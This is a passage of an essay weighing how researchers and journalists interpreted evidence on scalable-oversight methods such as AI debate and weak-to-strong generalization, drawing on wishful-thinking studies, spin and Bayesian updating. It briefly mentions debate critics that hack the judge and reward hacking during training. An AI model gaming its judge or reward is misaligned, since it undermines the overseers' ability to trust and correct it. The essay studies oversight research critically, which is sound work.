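| Setting and question | Samples | People | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
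| Games of chance, predict what will happen | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio of 2.26 |
| Games of chance, say how likely it is | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| More natural settings, say how likely it is | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

An odds ratio of 2.26 is about what we would see if 40 percent of people predicted a marked card when it meant a loss and 60 percent when it meant a gain. Yet when people estimated probabilities in games of chance, their hopes made no difference on average. In one set of experiments in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) showed people a two-colored grid or a jar of beads. Their estimates for a color were no higher when drawing it meant a gain than a loss. *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, a study of why people think their own risks are lower than other people's, is subtitled *An unsuccessful search for evidence of a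 genuinely motivational bias*.

The bias in predictions also tended to be larger when the chances were close to even and people had no better reason to choose one answer. By analogy, a researcher who has to say whether debate will work might say yes partly out of hope, but still give sensible odds when asked for them. An upbeat sentence in a paper is therefore poor evidence that its authors overestimated the odds.

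Fear may have a stronger effect than hope. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) suspected that laboratory studies had found little wishful thinking because they mostly offered prizes. In five experiments, 1,714 participants had to say which of two patterns they had seen. One pattern carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or, in most experiments, a loss of money. Their answers could not change that risk, so they did best by answering accurately. They were still worse at recognizing the pattern that carried the risk, especially when it was hard to make out.

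Raising the bonus for correct answers by a factor of up to 200 did not reduce the bias in the first three experiments. In the fourth, where participants could take longer to look, a larger bonus reduced the bias only among those who made the extra effort. When the team offered gains instead of losses, the bias disappeared and people leaned towards pessimism.

Scalable oversight resembles the threatening version of this experiment, because the evidence is ambiguous and many people in the field fear what will happen if nobody can supervise very capable systems. Wishful thinking is therefore more plausible here than the card games suggest. However, the commenters on LessWrong presumably had the same fears, and they were among the most skeptical readers of both the 2018 proposal and the 2023 paper.

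### Wanting a study to be right

Desire can also affect how people judge scientific evidence, which is closer to what happened with the AI results. In *Wishful Thinking*, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) recruited 36 people who expected to have children and thought home care was better for a child than day care. Half planned to use day care anyway. All read about two invented studies with opposite findings, one that randomly assigned children to home care or day care and one that matched similar children. The researchers varied which study favored day care.

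People who planned to use day care thought better of whichever method supported it. On a scale from 1 (day care far superior) to 9 (home care far superior), their average opinion moved from 7.72 to 4.89, while the others moved only from 7.89 to 7.17. The two groups started with nearly the same belief, so the difference seems to have come from what they wanted to be true. But with 18 people in each group, the study was too small to measure the effect precisely.

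A larger study, *The Heart Trumps the Head* (Tappin, van der Leer and McKay, 2017), found a more modest effect. Before the 2016 American presidential election, the team asked 900 people whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win, then showed them polls favoring one candidate. People shifted their expectations further towards the polls when these favored the candidate they wanted, whether or not they had expected that candidate to win. Desire accounted for about 4 percent of the variation that the other factors in the analysis did not explain. The team registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes the result more trustworthy.

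Disliking a conclusion may have a similar effect. *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* (Colombo, Bucher and Inbar, 2015) reported that people judged a scientific hypothesis differently when it offended them morally, even after accounting for how believable they had found it beforehand. Paying them to be accurate did not remove the bias.

Evidence about experts is weaker. In the forecasting study *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, experts tended to give higher probabilities to the scenarios they found more desirable (a correlation of 0.43). But ways of working may spread because people like them, in which case the experts were right to rate desirable scenarios as more likely.

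*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) seemed to offer much better evidence. It studied 71 research teams that had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Teams that favored immigration reported more positive effects than teams that opposed it, apparently because they chose different statistical models. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) identified a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the claim. After the error was corrected, the association was no longer statistically significant.

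Hope probably has some effect on how people read ambiguous evidence, but it is unclear how much it affects specialists reading papers in their own field. Wishful thinking does not easily explain the weak-to-strong generalization team's choice of experiments. They announced that a small model could draw out "most of GPT-4's capabilities", but they also designed and published an experiment in which nearly all of the gain disappeared. If they had persuaded themselves that the method worked, they would have had less reason to look for conditions in which it failed.

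### Choosing what to emphasize

People who study scientific reporting call wording "spin" when it makes a result look better than the data warrant. Spin doesn't require a false statement. Authors can lead with their best figure, leave out a condition, or describe a difference as a finding when it could easily be due to chance.

This explanation fits the AI results better than wishful thinking does. OpenAI's 2023 post and the abstracts of the 2018 debate paper and Google DeepMind's 2026 paper each highlight the most flattering result. In each case the authors also published the less flattering one, but put it where fewer people would see it.

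In their October 2026 paper, Carro and colleagues interpret a p-value of 1.0 as a success for debate but a failure for consultancy. In one version of their experiment, people watched a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after it, with a p-value of 1.0. The eight-point rise may be real, but the test gave no statistical evidence of a change. Carro and colleagues nevertheless write in the introduction that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics". In the next sentence, they report another p-value of 1.0, for consultancy, and conclude that consultancy did not improve accuracy.

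Researchers have also overstated discouraging results, as in the abstracts of the 2022 study of two-turn debates and the 2025 study of weak-to-strong generalization on unfamiliar data. Wishful thinking would not explain this, but a preference for findings that are simple to state would explain why researchers exaggerated both good and bad results.

### Money, hiring and reputation

OpenAI had reasons to present its research favorably. A company that develops powerful AI benefits from seeming able to control it, and its safety team has to compete for staff and computing power. OpenAI announced that it was hiring social scientists alongside its 2019 call for experiments with human participants, and it announced $10 million in grants alongside the weak-to-strong paper. University researchers need to publish, which is easier when a method looks promising.

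These incentives are real, but they do not show that anyone exaggerated because of them. Some errors went against the company's interest. In its post for general readers, Anthropic apparently misidentified the method it had tried on a production model, which made its result look worse than it was. University researchers also overstated their results. For example, a New York University team called debate training well suited to supervising more sophisticated models without having tried it on any such model.

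OpenAI's team also warned that RLHF, on which the company's products relied, might not work for much more capable systems. The team may have been candid about a weakness in the company's methods, but a team that wants a bigger budget also benefits from saying both that the problem is serious and that it is making progress. The 2023 experiments gave some support to both claims, so we can't tell from the public statements alone whether the evidence or the budget influenced them more.

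Incentives probably affect which results a company promotes more than they affect the numbers in its papers. Testing this would require comparing how companies and universities describe results of similar strength, including results they decided not to announce.

### How later papers restate the results

Readers may know the original paper only from one sentence in another paper's introduction. The examples below are only a selection, so they can't show how common each kind of restatement is.

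In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues wrote that Burns and colleagues had shown that weak supervision can draw out a strong model's capabilities, which established that weak-to-strong oversight is "viable in principle". The first claim is fair if we add that weak supervision worked much better on some tasks than on others. The second goes further than the experiment, because a student can learn to avoid its supervisor's mistakes without the supervisor recognizing the better answer, whereas the weak judge in a debate has to reach the right verdict.

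*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) calls the method a promising approach, "bridging the gap between human oversight and superhuman AI capabilities". No experiment has involved a superhuman system, so this can only describe an aim, though it reads like an achievement. The next paragraph is more careful and says that errors in the weak labels fundamentally constrain the approach. The paper proposes a way to reduce those errors, so its introduction has to present the method as both important and unfinished. Many papers that improve on earlier work have the same need, which may be enough to explain such sentences even if their authors don't believe them literally.

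Recent papers on debate have been more careful about its record. Elasky and colleagues begin by saying that debate has helped in some settings but not in others, especially those where nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on training, list the 2022 failures and the mixed results since then along with the successes. Carro and colleagues also call the evidence mixed, but they say the 2022 failures came from debates "without full information access". The judges in those debates could in fact consult the story throughout. A reader could conclude that they failed because they lacked the text, when the later successes came from studies that hid it.

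Later papers can also restate a tentative finding as a rule. Elasky and colleagues called their two conditions for debate to help a hypothesis, because they had tested only five pairings of models, and said the conditions did not apply neatly to debates in which each side is assigned an answer. Within months, Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues had both reported that debate helps "only when" the critic is better than the judge at recognizing right answers, without mentioning the five pairings. Elasky and colleagues are partly responsible, since their abstract states the conditions without that warning.

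### The case that the readings were reasonable

A proof of concept only has to show that something can happen. Before 2018, nobody had shown an honest agent winning this kind of game against a liar, and before 2023 there was little evidence about students far more capable than their supervisors. Both results were good reasons for more research. Most of the outside experts journalists quoted in 2018 treated the debate paper this way, and so did OpenAI.

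The original papers also described most of the problems that later experiments confirmed, including debate's dependence on a good judge and the failure of the confidence loss on preference data. Readers who overlooked these problems can't say the papers hid them, though they can fairly blame OpenAI for the opening of its post.

People who hoped debate would work also published much of the evidence against it. Christiano helped propose debate and later, with Barnes, described obfuscated arguments. Google DeepMind researchers published the mixed results of 2024, and some of them went on to train models by debate. In the training paper, Kenton and colleagues call their results a "positive update" on whether debate is feasible, but warn about critics that hack the judge.

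The same paper says its authors think debate is more likely than other remedies to keep preventing reward hacking as models improve, because the model itself helps the judge. They did not compare debate experimentally with the alternatives they mention, such as updating the reward model during training. But they present the claim as an opinion and give their reason, so readers can decide how much weight it deserves.

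On this evidence, it was correct to read the early results as a reason to continue. But some claims wrongly generalized from one kind of task to a model's overall capabilities, or from a small experiment to the supervision of superhuman systems. Authors made some of these claims, and journalists and later researchers made others.

### When skeptics read too little into a result

Skeptics can make the opposite mistake by treating a failure of one protocol as a failure of the whole method. For example, someone who had tested debate only with the gpt-oss models used by Elasky and colleagues might have concluded that debate does not help when the judge can see everything. Testing with the pair of Claude models would have suggested that it does.

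A rough calculation shows how far one experiment should move us. Suppose a researcher gives debate a 20 percent chance of helping weak judges in general. Suppose also that a typical experiment would report a gain 60 percent of the time if debate does help, and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. After one positive result, the probability that debate helps is:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43 percent

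If the next experiment finds nothing, the probability falls to about 27 percent. The researcher should then be less confident than before the failure but slightly more confident than at the start, and neither experiment comes close to settling the question.

A null result from a weak test should count for even less. If short written arguments produced a measurable gain only 25 percent of the time even when longer debates work well, a null result would lower the researcher's confidence only from 43 to 41 percent. This is a fair defense of debate against the 2022 studies, which allowed at most one reply. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about judge studies in general. In their experiment, debate helped mainly during training, which a study of untrained debaters could not have detected.

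However, if supporters can blame the protocol for every failure, no experiment can count against debate. To make debate testable, they would have to say beforehand which protocols should work, and accept a failure of one of those as evidence against the method.

### Telling hope from distorted belief

Krizan and Windschitl suggest that desire has less influence on a judgment when people expect somebody to check it, which is why predictions made in advance are useful. Nobody can check forecasts about superhuman systems yet, so researchers would have to predict the results of experiments that can be run sooner. The physics team at OpenAI did something close to this when it set a target for its judges' accuracy, though it never claimed to have met that target.

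Forecasting does not remove the bias by itself, although written forecasts let other people see the error. Massey et al. (2011) found that sports fans stayed too optimistic about their favorite teams for a whole season, despite regular feedback and rewards for accuracy. They suggest that experience helps people tell likely wins from unlikely ones but also gives them more ways to justify what they want to believe.

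Another good sign is whether people lower their confidence after a failure, and the record here is fairly good. Barnes and Christiano lowered their expectations of debate, and Burns and colleagues and Anthropic's researchers softened claims in other versions of their papers. None of them gave probabilities before and after, so we can tell that their confidence fell but not by how much.

Even a small chance that a method works can be reason enough to study it, so people can also justify the effort without claiming success. A team that says so openly doesn't need to present a two-point gain as closing 45 percent of a gap.

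Elasky and colleagues propose checking two conditions before relying on debate. Researchers could test this well by checking the conditions for ten new pairs of models, publishing a prediction of whether debate will help for each pair, and only then running the full comparison with consultancy. If debate helped in about half of the pairs, guessing would get all ten predictions right only about once in a thousand tries.
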